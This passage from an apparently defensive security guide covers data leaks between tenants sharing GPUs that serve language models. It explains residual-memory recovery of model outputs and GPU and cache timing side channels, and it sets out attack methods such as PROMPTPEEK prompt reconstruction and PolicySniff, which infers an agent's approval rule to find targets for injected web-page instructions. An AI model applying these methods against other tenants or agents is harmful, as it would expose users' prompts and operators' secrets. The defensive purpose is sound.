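The attacker reconstructed the chat in two stages, first identifying the model and then recovering its answer. As the victim's GPU worked through the layers, pieces of the weights passed through local memory, and the attacker collected around 80 MB of them. This was enough to recognise which public model was running, so the attacker could download the whole model. A language model's last layer scores every possible next token by multiplying a large table of weights by a short list of numbers. The table was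 too big to steal, but the downloaded model included it, and the list fitted entirely into local memory. The attacker stole the list and repeated the multiplication to work out each token of the answer. The recovered text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow.

In the demonstration, though, Sorensen and Khlaaf attacked a modified version of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. They had replaced one of its multiplication routines with a version they considered more typical, and they thought a more complex attack would work without the change. The method also needs a public model, and tenant A's is not public. Because tenants A and B use GPU 7 at different times, tenant B would find at most a few megabytes in local memory, compared with 75 GB in main memory. The flaw would matter much more if the operator began time-slicing an affected card.

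The vendors responded at very different speeds:

| Vendor | Latest published position |
|---|---|
| AMD | Optional protection since May 2024, off by default; list of fixed drivers last revised in July 2025 |
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; M2 still leaking in Sorensen's 2024 talk |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices, January 2024 |
| Imagination | Fixed in its December 2023 driver release |
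| NVIDIA, Arm | Not affected, according to both companies |
| Intel | No reply to the researchers, who saw no leak on the device they tested |

AMD matters most for servers. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that stops processes from running at the same time and clears registers between them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a small program called the "cleaner shader" also clears local memory. An administrator has to turn the mode on and can read the setting back to confirm it. Support for older cards has arrived piecemeal. Shanmugam (2025), in *drm/amdgpu/gfx10*, added the cleaner shader for one more generation in May 2025. The driver has since gained an option that makes processes take turns without clearing memory between them, so the administrator should check that both turn-taking and clearing are on.

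A GPU has to run a computation and clear the local memory it used as one step that nothing can interrupt. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* explains that one open-source driver for AMD cards already wiped local memory, but it used a separate GPU kernel to do so. An attacker's GPU kernel could be queued between the victim's and the wipe.

Similar flaws keep appearing. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* covers pixel data left in registers. The remedy is the same optional mode, and AMD was still releasing fixed drivers in February 2026. In May, AMD (2026) announced that its GPU firmware had not properly cleaned up registers shared between virtual machines, so an administrator of one could access them from another. The fix for the MI300X, a data-centre card, dates from June 2025, so an operator who waited for the announcement before updating would have gone without it for eleven months.

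### When to clear

| Method | Main gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear main memory at allocation | Old data stays until someone needs the space | Programs wait as they start |
| Clear main memory at release | Misses memory that a program keeps and reuses | Extra work as programs end |
| Clear local memory and registers between processes | Leaves main memory alone | Processes can't run side by side |
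| Reset the GPU between customers | May leave main memory intact | Interrupts everyone on the card |
| Never share the GPU | None between tenants while the rule holds | Idle hardware |

Clearing memory at allocation stops a tenant who gets memory from the driver in the normal way from reading leftover data. It doesn't stop someone who reads the card's memory without allocating any, which is why Maurice and colleagues preferred clearing at release. Neither method helps when memory never returns to the driver. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that PyTorch, the library many serving programs are built on, holds on to GPU memory and may reuse it for different requests or users.

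The best measurements of clearing time come from small devices in which the processor and GPU share one memory. In *UMLoad*, Wang, Yang and Chen (2026) measured 0.63 seconds to clear 6 GB for a KV cache on an Intel chip. Across devices from three makers, clearing took 41 to 96 per cent of the time needed to allocate 1 GiB. The processor did the clearing, but the GPU could fill the same memory 2.5 to 6.4 times faster. Wang and colleagues' own system uses the GPU instead, and still clears every page before use.

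A data-centre card should be much quicker. An H100 moves roughly 3 TB per second to and from its main memory, so in principle it could overwrite all 80 GB in about 30 milliseconds. Even if clearing took a hundred times longer, three seconds would hardly matter for a card that someone rents overnight. The slowdown from clearing local memory is harder to estimate. AMD expects the slowdown from its mode to depend mainly on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel, with a smaller loss from the clearing itself, but gives no numbers.

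Resetting the card may not clear its memory. In the 2014 tests, the strings survived a reset when ECC was off. Those cards are long out of date and current ones may behave differently, but an operator should test this before relying on a reset. Reserving GPUs 4 to 7 for tenant A would avoid sharing but leave four cards idle every night, which is reasonable for very valuable weights but hard to justify for most others.

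For GPU 7, the sensible choice is to use a driver that clears memory at release and have the operator overwrite all of the card's memory before tenant B gets it. Tenant A can also overwrite its own buffers before it leaves, but this isn't reliable. Maurice and colleagues ran an ordinary program that allocated and wiped as much memory as it could, and they still recovered data from parts the program had never received. In local memory, a compiler may also delete the clearing instructions because nothing seems to use the result afterwards.

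### An acceptance test

The method that found these leaks also works as a check on the defences. An operator should run it on its own machines, with two test accounts that have the same rights as real tenants:

1. Generate a long random marker, record it, and confirm that it isn't already in the memory under test.
2. As the first tenant, write the marker to as much main memory, local memory and register space as possible.
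3. Search for the marker while the first program still holds the memory. If the search misses it now, a later miss will prove nothing.
4. End the tenancy. Repeat the test with a normal exit, a crash, a deleted container and, where it applies, a deleted virtual machine.
5. As the second tenant, claim as much memory as possible and read it before writing anything.
6. If tenants ever share the card at the same time, run both programs together for a long period and search local memory and registers repeatedly.
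7. Treat any copy of the marker as a failure and take the card out of shared use.

The whole test should run again after every driver or firmware update and after any change to ECC, the sharing mode or the setting that keeps the driver loaded. Two of those settings were enough to reverse the result in 2014. A random marker is better than a simple number because it can't plausibly turn up by chance. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) uses identifiers with 122 random bits. A random marker also avoids false alarms. In the LeftoverLocals tests, the Arm devices returned nonzero values that Arm concluded did not come from a leak.

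If GPU 7 passes, tenant A could lower this threat's likelihood rating from 3 to 1, which reduces its score from 12 to 4. A pass does not rule out a leak. The second program sees only the memory that the driver gives it, so the marker may survive elsewhere on the card. A leak from local memory depends on which GPU kernel runs next, so the test may have missed it. The result applies only to the card model and driver version tested, and the test does not cover timing leaks.

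Clearing GPU memory does not clear the host's memory. Ibrahim and colleagues put markers into prompts for local language models and recovered them from the serving program's host memory after the answer was complete. The software had copied the markers several times while handling each request. Clearing the host memory removed much of this residue, but not all.

Markers can also help detect leaks in daily operation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes occasionally planting unique strings in one tenant's text and scanning other tenants' outputs for them. This could catch a mistake in the serving software that a GPU test would miss, but only if the leaked string appears in an answer.

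### Memory bugs in running GPU programs

Clearing memory doesn't protect data that a program is still using. Programmers usually write GPU kernels in variants of C or C++, which don't automatically check that each memory access stays within the intended block. If a kernel uses a length from a user without checking it, a malformed request could make the kernel read or overwrite the memory next to that block.

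In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (2024), Yanan Guo, Zhenkai Zhang and Jun Yang showed that an attacker could use such overflows to inject code into a GPU program or misuse code already in it, and that GPUs lacked basic protections against this.

The page tables still limit the damage to one process. An attacker would have to corrupt them, for instance by flipping bits, to reach another tenant's memory this way. But damage to even one process is serious, because tenant A's serving process holds the weights and the text of all its current users.

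Checking every memory access would prevent most of these bugs. WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the GPU, does this and also clears local memory before use, but Trail of Bits describes the overhead as significant. *GPUArmor* (2025) proposes splitting the work between hardware and software to reduce the overhead of memory safety. Until GPUs have such protection, tenant A can run its GPU kernels under a memory checker before release and review any custom kernels that handle users' input. Customers with especially sensitive data can have their own serving process.

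### CloakLM: hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, which Jain, Go and Mahajan published in June 2026, starts from the assumption that an attacker will manage to copy raw GPU memory or record the traffic on PCIe, the link between the host and the GPU. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and places each one in a long, unbroken stretch of memory. That order lets an attacker turn a heap of raw bytes back into a working model. CloakLM disrupts it in three ways:

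- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights over random 2 MB pages of physical memory and can reshuffle them later. The page tables keep track, so the model runs as before.
- It fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which slows down copying and obscures the real transfers.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges backed by neighbouring physical pages from 91 to 2 per cent. Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from memory dumps. Without CloakLM they rebuilt up to 11 GB in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild 64 MB in the same time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. They lacked the recording hardware for the attack on the PCIe link, so they simulated the attack, using a small image-style classifier instead of a language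 model. Shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to 50, no better than chance.

The overhead is small. The added traffic lengthened loading by 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter one, and each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Individual prefill and decode steps ran no slower. Total performance held steady with one reshuffle every 1,500 steps and fell when reshuffling was more frequent.

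CloakLM makes attacks harder but doesn't make the weights secret. It depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and driver being trustworthy, because anyone who can read the page tables can undo the shuffling. It therefore doesn't protect tenant A if tenant B runs the machine. Jain and colleagues leave leftover-memory attacks out of scope and don't shuffle the KV cache to protect users' text.

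The attacker in the test knew the model's design and one correct answer, but had no similar model for comparison. Each 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights in readable form. If tenant A had adapted its model from a public one, an attacker might be able to match each page to the public model and put the pages back in order.

Encrypting the GPU's main memory would be a stronger defence, but the sources disagree about which cards do it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory and that its successor, the B100, does, though no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential computing controls access to this memory on both generations but does not encrypt it. A buyer who needs protection against physical probing should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether the exact card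 encrypts its main memory.

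## Choosing how tenants share GPUs: what leaks through timing

Wiping memory protects the data a tenant leaves behind, but a tenant's programs also leak information while they run, because they affect how fast other tenants' programs run. This threat ranked last on the example server because tenant B has GPU 7 to itself at night. But few customers need all of an 80 GB card, and the operator could earn more by splitting it between tenants. What tenant A would then leak depends on how the operator splits the card.

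MPS is the closest form of sharing, because it runs GPU kernels from several programs at the same time. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, rule it out for customers who distrust each other because it doesn't isolate errors, so one program can interfere with another. The remaining options are time-slicing, virtual GPUs, MIG and separate GPUs in one server. Researchers have demonstrated a timing leak in each, but what they learned and what they had to assume vary widely.

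### Time-slicing

Under time-slicing, only one program uses the GPU at a time, so two tenants can't compete for its cache or multiprocessors at the same moment, but they can still detect each other's turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, timed a GPU kernel that did no useful work. Whenever the GPU interrupted this kernel to give another program a turn, the measured time included that turn. They used a long series of these timings to track how heavily the other program used the GPU from moment to moment.

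On three gaming cards, Kim and colleagues used these timings to work out which of 20 image-recognition networks a neighbour was training. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of actual cases identified, was 94.4 per cent. Random guessing would be right about 5 per cent of the time. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used. It fell to about 86 per cent when a steady number of other programs ran on the card, and to as low as 50 per cent when that number differed between the attacker's rehearsal and the attack.

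Dividing the cache wouldn't stop this, since the timing kernel barely uses it. Kim and colleagues proposed giving every program turns of equal length but didn't test this. It would hide a tenant's activity only if the GPU kept to the full turn even when that tenant had nothing to run, which would lose much of the efficiency gained by sharing.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same timing method to an AI agent. Agents can delete files or send messages for their users. The operator often states in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, whether the agent must ask before doing anything serious. *PolicySniff* tests whether an attacker can find out which of two such rules a neighbour's agent is running under. This would help the attacker because an agent that doesn't have to ask is a better target for malicious instructions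 hidden in a web page.

The leak comes from the design of the model Fu and colleagues used, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks called experts and pass each token through only a few of them. Both rules had the same number of tokens, and the model had processed and cached the rule before timing began, so the GPU was working on the same task text in either case. But the task's tokens draw on the cached rule, and under a different rule some of them go to different experts. The serving software ran each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so the rule affected the total time. In one test, the average difference was about 80 milliseconds per request.

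In the main experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns within one MIG instance of an A100. Fu and colleagues identified the rule with a balanced accuracy of 94.17 per cent on tasks the user had not approved. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two rules, so guessing scores 50 per cent. When they included tasks with other authorisation states, such as approved or revoked, they were right in 1,093 of 1,200 decisions. They were right 88.82 per cent of the time even on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules.

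These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker knew both candidate rules, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had tried both rules beforehand with the same model on the same GPU. The victim handled one request at a time, and no third tenant was active.

The attack also slowed the victim noticeably, raising its median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When Fu and colleagues probed less often, the median rose only to 3.8 seconds, but the attack's accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. Tenant A could set an alarm for slow responses, but it would be weak evidence of an attack, because any busy neighbour slows down a time-sliced GPU.

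The simplest fix is to keep other tenants' programs off the GPU, or off the MIG instance, that serves the agent. A timing program in a neighbouring instance of the same card detected nothing. The choice of serving software may matter too. Fu and colleagues saw vLLM launch the same set of 216 GPU kernels at each of 360 decode steps, which suggests it would leak less. But they didn't try the attack on vLLM, and their attack times prefill, not decode.

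An operator can also take the rule out of the prompt and have a separate program approve or block each action the model proposes. In a test, the attacker's accuracy fell from 95.83 to 37.50 per cent, counting every undecided case as an error. The approving program received reliable labels for each action, which the operator of a real agent would first need a way to produce.

### Virtual GPUs

Giving each tenant a virtual machine doesn't stop timing leaks if the tenants' vGPUs take turns on the same card, because some of the GPU's state remains after each switch.

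Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, filled the address-translation buffers (TLBs) with translations for their own memory, waited for the victim's turn to pass, and then timed their own accesses to see which translations the victim had pushed out. This gave them a rough picture of the victim's memory use. The attack was easier because GPU programs in these virtual machines received the same virtual addresses on every run, even with address randomisation on, so the same activity tended to leave the same pattern.

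The attacker needed only an ordinary rented virtual machine on the same card. Jin and colleagues worked mainly with NVIDIA's A10, which they describe as the usual choice for vGPU rentals at the large clouds. In one case study they identified, with up to 91 per cent accuracy, the web pages that a virtual desktop user was visiting. In the other they detected hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2.

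Neither victim was a language model, so it's unclear how much the method would reveal about tenant A's users. But Kim and colleagues recognised neural networks from the length of turns alone, and these vGPUs take turns too. Tenant A should assume that a neighbour could identify its model.

NVIDIA concluded the behaviour was not a bug and lifted its embargo on the findings in March 2025. It also said its newer GPU designs would isolate the translation buffers better. On a card that supports MIG, the operator can avoid the turn-taking by giving each vGPU its own instance.

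### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG is the strictest way to divide a single card. The attacks on it exploit what still reaches across the whole card.

Zhang and colleagues reported the first such gap to NVIDIA in October 2022 and published it in 2023. On Ampere cards such as the A100, MIG did not divide the last level of the address-translation buffers between instances. By creating contention there, a program in one instance could send data to another at up to 31,000 bits per second, with about 99.8 per cent accuracy. The researchers demonstrated this on a commercial cloud. They could also tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using, although they called that part preliminary.

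NVIDIA says its next generation, Hopper, closes this gap. An operator who still rents out instances of A100s should assume it remains open on them.

Hopper has its own leak, described in *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026). It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. Launching a GPU kernel on an H100 automatically triggers barriers, which slightly affect the L2 cache of every instance, not just the one that launched the kernel. A certain type of read in a neighbouring instance then takes about 0.7 per cent longer, a delay steady enough to reveal when the first instance is launching GPU kernels.

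Language models launch many GPU kernels. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, launched about 19,000. The timing of these launches differs between models, and from three-second traces Gu and colleagues identified which of 20 models was running, with an F1 score of 94.28 per cent. Timing also differs between prefill and decode. Prefill uses longer kernels, so launches are further apart, whereas decode launches many short ones in quick succession. The length of the decode phase reveals the number of tokens in the answer. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, the attacker got the exact number 97.4 per cent of the time. Prompt lengths were harder to work out, and for some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, prefill was too short to measure well.

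The result for answer lengths assumes that the victim handles one request at a time. When a server processes many users' requests together, as vLLM does, the attacker may see when several answers end but can't tell whose they are. Gu and colleagues point out that large services seldom run on MIG, while a small instance is likely to serve one person. Tenant A's main model is therefore a poor target, but a small model it ran for a single user on part of a card would be a good one.

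In the same experiment on an A100 or an A30, the spying failed because launching a GPU kernel didn't trigger barriers. Two cooperating programs could still communicate, because direct barrier instructions affected other instances. Replacing A100s with H100s may therefore close the leak through the translation buffers but allow spying through the barriers. Changing the driver version made no difference on either generation.

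Tenants have only awkward defences. They can rent a second instance to issue barriers at random. They can also merge the model's work into fewer, longer GPU kernels, but this takes a lot of engineering when the code relies on closed libraries.

Power readings can also leak information between MIG instances. In another of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a program in one instance encoded a message by alternating between computing and idling every half second. A second program, running as a different user in the neighbouring instance, read the whole board's power consumption through NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring interface and recovered all 25,920 bits. The operator can easily prevent this by denying tenants access to board-level power readings.

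### PAGE404 and NVIDIA's reply

*PAGE404*, published in October 2026, concerns the GH200, a module that joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. If a GPU program keeps using a page in host memory, the driver moves that page to GPU memory, where access is faster. Hardware counters track this use and alert the driver when it passes a threshold. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all the MIG instances on the card share the counters, of which there are only 256.

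This lets one tenant influence whether another's pages move. If a program takes over a counter its neighbour was using, the count restarts and the neighbour's page stays in host memory longer. The neighbour can detect this by timing its own reads. Two cooperating programs in separate instances used the effect to send about 8,500 bits per second, with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. They could also communicate through the shared driver by delaying each other's page moves. This channel reached 8,100 bits per second but worked in only about half of the runs.

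Delays in the driver also leak information about neighbours who aren't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell, with up to 94 per cent accuracy, which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. When they trained their classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, still far better than guessing. They also identified programs that used only the CPU, not the GPU, with up to 89 per cent accuracy.

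They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, counting the prompt and answer together. With Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average, in a test that used only 20 prompts and ran one request at a time. The attacker learns roughly how long an exchange was but none of its words.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It told the researchers that the leak is coarse and that tenants who distrust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection, and that tenants on a machine with several GH200s can still delay one another through the driver and memory management.

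The researchers have the stronger argument about NVLink, since the counters and the driver carry the signal. NVIDIA has a fair point that the leak is coarse when the victim isn't cooperating, because the attacks recover names and lengths, not text. But several thousand bits per second is plenty for a malicious program already inside a victim's container to send data out. An operator who uses MIG to separate customers should record the leak as a residual risk, however NVIDIA classifies it.

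Operators can't fix the counters, because NVIDIA would have to divide them among the instances in hardware. Using vGPU to give each tenant a separate driver might remove the delays, but NVIDIA doesn't yet support vGPU on Arm machines. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also warn that similar delays could then appear in the vGPU manager. For now, the cautious choice is to give each GH200 to one tenant at a time.

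### Separate GPUs in one server

Tenants who each have their own GPU don't share GPU caches, migration counters or turns on a GPU, but their cards may still use the same host memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues showed in November 2026 that sharing host memory is enough to leak information. Their attacker used one GPU to time reads of its own buffer in host memory. The reads took longer when a victim's GPU was writing to many different pages of the same memory.

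The number of pages mattered more than the amount of data. At a constant 4 GB per second, a victim that kept reusing a small region barely affected the attacker's read times, while one that spread its writes over a large region slowed the reads by about 80 nanoseconds. This is probably because the IOMMU has to look up each new page in tables held in host memory. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it on again. Switching it off isn't a sensible defence, though, because the IOMMU also keeps each card out of other tenants' memory.

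Two cooperating programs could send 20 bits per second in this way, and a 512-bit message arrived without errors. At 100 bits per second, about 9 per cent of the bits were wrong.

Song and colleagues then spied on language models that weren't cooperating. They calibrated the attack on one run of the victim and tested it on a new one. The rank correlation between the estimated and true answer lengths was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the attacker had put all the answers in the right order. This result needs several qualifications:

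- The victim kept part of its model in host memory and wrote to host memory steadily while it was generating text.
- Host memory had to be under load. The attacker could create this load itself, at some cost.
- The requests were at least a couple of seconds apart. With gaps of a second or less, the attacker couldn't separate them.
- The 0.99 counts only runs in which the attacker could tell where each request began and ended. For the three larger models, this worked in six runs out of nine.
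- The researchers set the answer lengths in advance. When the model decided for itself when to stop, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80.

Length can also reveal a refusal if a model's refusals are much shorter than its answers. The attacker detected refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent for the smallest model tested, but 65 and 82 per cent in two runs of a larger one. The method failed on Mistral 7B, which answered almost all the forbidden questions at full length.

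Song and colleagues tested a more typical server running vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that moves parts of the KV cache to host memory. In four set-ups meant to provoke a leak, the attacker did no better than chance at telling whether the model was active. One probable reason is that this software writes to host memory in short bursts, which keeps the average load low. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models that did leak their answer lengths ran on a different machine.

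Tenant A's weights fit on its GPUs, so this channel currently poses little risk to it. It should still record, in its entry for the timing risk, that its acceptance of the risk ends if it starts keeping weights in host memory. An alarm for slow responses wouldn't reveal this kind of spying. One victim generated 3.06 tokens per second whether or not the attacker was timing its reads.

Putting tenants on different memory controllers almost eliminates the signal. On a server with two processors, the attacker's reads took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller, and 0.3 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the other one. Suppose the example server also has two processors, with GPUs 0 to 3 attached to one and GPUs 4 to 7 to the other. At night, tenant A uses GPUs 0 to 3 and tenant B uses GPU 7, so they are already mostly separated. The operator only has to check the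 wiring and make sure each tenant's host memory belongs to the same processor as its GPUs.

If the tenants must share a controller, the victim can hide its pattern by always writing to a large region of memory. With 256 MiB of this padding, even an attacker who retrained on the padded traffic did no better than chance. Nobody has yet measured how much the padding would slow a real service.

Data can also leak over direct links between GPUs. Fu and colleagues sent data from one card to another through the second card's L2 cache, and 99.994 per cent of the bits arrived intact. Their program had permission to access the second card's memory over NVLink. Operators should never grant that permission between different tenants' GPUs.

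### What the bit rates mean

The rates in bits per second all assume a cooperating sender, such as a malicious program that entered tenant A's container inside a software library and can already read the secret. At 8,500 bits per second, sending tenant A's 140 GB of weights takes about 4.2 years, while sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds. The table applies the same calculation to the other channels and to a 500-token prompt at 17 bits per token.

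| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 500-token prompt | 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation buffers, between MIG instances | 31,000 | 0.008 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.1 years |
| Migration counters, between MIG instances | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 1 second | 4.2 years |
| Memory barriers, between MIG instances | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 23 years |
| Host memory, between separate GPUs | 20 | 13 seconds | 7 minutes | 1,800 years |

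Errors reduce these rates a little. Gu and colleagues calculate the usable capacity of a channel as

C = R × (1 − H(e)), with H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e),

where R is the raw rate and e the share of bits that arrive wrong. Their 1,570 bits per second is already the usable capacity. For the migration counters, an error rate of 1.5 per cent gives H = 0.11, so the 8,500 bits per second shrink to roughly 7,500. Sending the weights then takes 4.7 years instead of 4.2.

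Compressing the weights first could shorten these times by more than errors lengthen them. The planted program could reduce each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually lowers a model's quality only slightly. The copy would then be 35 GB. Sending it through the old translation-buffer channel would take about 15 weeks, if nobody noticed and both programs kept running throughout. Sending it across separate GPUs would still take more than 400 years.

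If the 256-bit key decrypts tenant A's stored weights and the attacker has already copied the encrypted file from a backup, 13 seconds of signalling is enough to leak the whole model. Slowing the channel hardly helps when the secret is this small. Tenant A is better off keeping the key out of any container that runs other people's code and changing it regularly.

An unwitting victim leaks far less than a cooperating sender can transmit. In *Behind Bars*, identifying one model out of 20 reveals at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and an answer length between 30 and 100 tokens reveals at most another 6.1 bits. A three-second trace therefore yields at most about 10 bits, while a cooperating sender could have transmitted about 4,700 in the same time. *PolicySniff* recovered a single bit, the choice between two rules, from two requests of about 7.5 seconds each.

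A leak of a few bits can still do harm, depending on what it reveals. An attacker may gain more from learning that a law firm's model has just refused a question, or that an agent will act without asking, than from a megabyte of weights.

### Matching the mode to the secret

Suppose the operator offers tenant A a cheap MIG instance on GPU 7 for a small model that screens prompts one at a time, and tenant B has the instance next to it. If GPU 7 is an H100, this setup is close to the one in which the attack in *Behind Bars* worked. Tenant B could learn which screening model is running and perhaps the length of each output. It couldn't read the prompts with any of these methods. If tenant A's users would object to leaking the model's identity or output lengths, the small model should run on one of tenant A's own cards.

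The attacker also has to get onto the victim's machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research that demonstrated this on cloud platforms, and a customer who rents by the hour can keep returning a card and renting another. The operator can make this harder by reserving a pool of servers for sensitive work and admitting only customers it knows.

Timing is only one reason to separate tenants. Containers on MIG instances or separate GPUs still depend on one shared driver, and a flaw in it could expose them all at once. The table below therefore recommends virtual machines for the more valuable secrets, although they do little against timing by themselves. The table does not cover leaks between users of the same serving program, which can occur through shared prompt caches however the operator divides the hardware.

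| What tenant A wants to hide | Closest sharing to accept | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the other tenants are colleagues | Time-slicing | Limit how much memory each program can take |
| An agent's approval rule | MIG | Enforce the rule outside the model if possible |
| The text of prompts and answers, but not their length or the model's name | MIG, with a virtual machine for each tenant where the hardware supports it | Withhold board-level power readings; keep untrusted code out of tenant A's containers |
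| What someone does on a virtual desktop | Separate GPUs | Don't let vGPUs take turns on one card |
| The model's name, the length of answers or the fact of a refusal | Separate GPUs on different memory controllers | Give each tenant host memory on its own processor; block access between tenants' GPUs |
| Encryption keys and passwords | Separate GPUs on different memory controllers, with virtual machines | Keep them out of containers that run other people's code |
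| The weights | Separate GPUs with virtual machines, or a whole server for the most valuable models | Guard first against a takeover of the host, which is far faster than any timing channel |

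## Prompt leaks from shared caches in the serving software

Giving tenant A its own GPUs, or even its own server, doesn't separate tenant A's customers from one another. Their requests all go through one serving program, which by default reuses results from one customer's prompt to speed up another's. Prompt leaks through this reuse rank fifth among the threats to the example server.

### How a fast answer gives away a prompt

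Prefix caching reuses the KV cache when two prompts begin with exactly the same text. This shortens prefill and so reduces the time to first token, the wait before an answer begins.

Suppose a server takes 30 milliseconds per request, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token of the prompt. A law firm asks it to summarise a draft merger agreement of 3,000 tokens. A few minutes later, a rival who has obtained the same draft submits it from another account. The first token of the reply arrives after about 35 milliseconds, instead of the 330 it would take if nobody else had sent the draft, so the rival learns that someone else is working on the merger.

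In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, the security blogger obormot (2026) tried this kind of confirmation on vLLM with a small model and a 619-token system prompt. Obormot timed each candidate once. The correct one took 76 milliseconds, and four wrong ones took 133 to 136.

Discovering text that the attacker doesn't already have is harder. Suppose the firm's prompts consist of a known template followed by a client's name. A correct guess at the name might let the server reuse one more cache block, which holds 16 tokens in vLLM. The answer would then arrive only 1.6 milliseconds sooner, a gap that ordinary variation in response times can easily hide.

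### Reconstructing unknown prompts

On a quiet local network, an attacker can detect when a prompt matches a cached one by even one more token. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SGLang, an open-source serving program that matches prompts token by token. A single reading detected 88 per cent of cache hits but mistook 10 per cent of misses for hits. With ten readings, the detection rate rose to 99 per cent and the false-positive rate fell to 0.3 per cent.

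They then tried to recover 200 hidden system prompts, using a second language model to guess each next token. Each recovered token took about 111 requests. The attack recovered 11.6 tokens on average from the half of the prompts where it did best, and the longest recovered stretch was 81 tokens. It recovered mostly the openings of prompts, because it stopped whenever 80 guesses failed to find the next token.

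Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, presented an attack called PROMPTPEEK in February 2025 that doesn't depend on precise timing. When requests were queueing, SGLang's default scheduler first served those with the longest match in the cache, so the order of the answers revealed which guess was right. They tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100, with three levels of prior knowledge:

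| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered in full or in part | Average share of the unknown text recovered | Guesses per token, by type of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 81% | 126–212 |
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input, but not the template | 98% | 91% | 18–59 |

The attack was weaker on unusual text than the first row suggests. With no prior knowledge, it fully recovered only 56 of 180 irregularly worded prompts from an online marketplace. Personal details were much easier to get when the attacker knew the template. In one health template, 60 guesses revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height.

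The guess counts leave out the filler requests that the attack also needs, and they come from tests with a single victim. In a separate test, the attack recovered less text once more than 200 users shared the GPU, because their requests pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache. Wu and colleagues didn't test the attack on a public cloud, where a guess may go to a server that doesn't hold the victim's data.

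### What audits of commercial services found

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and at seven of these one customer could get a cache hit from an unrelated customer's prompt. OpenAI was among the seven because it shared a cache between customers for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared the cache only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation said.

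After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the leak in its search model. Song and colleagues had reported their own findings in September. They noticed that by late December the timing difference for GPT-4o mini was no longer stable, although the API still reported cache hits.

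Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one extra token over the internet, and they doubted that the token-by-token attacks shown in the laboratory were a practical threat. On public services, the more realistic danger is an attacker confirming a text they already have or filling a few gaps in a known template.

Separating customers by account also fails if an application sends all its users' requests through one account. Song and colleagues built such an application, a document summariser, on DeepSeek's API. One user could tell, with 89 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent false alarms, which of 200 documents another had uploaded. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines the same weakness in relay services that pool their customers' API keys. Tenant A therefore has to keep its customers apart itself, even if its provider separates accounts properly.

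Some applications add a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer to any question with a similar meaning, so an attacker doesn't need the exact wording of another user's request. Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, by looking for requests that linked a particular person to a particular illness. They detected 81 per cent of these requests with one probe and 95 per cent with five. But 12 to 15 per cent of requests about the same person and a different illness also triggered a match.

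### Models that keep a recurrent state

Many newer models use a growing KV cache in only some of their layers. The other layers keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with every token. *DASC* (2026) lists the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 among the models built this way.

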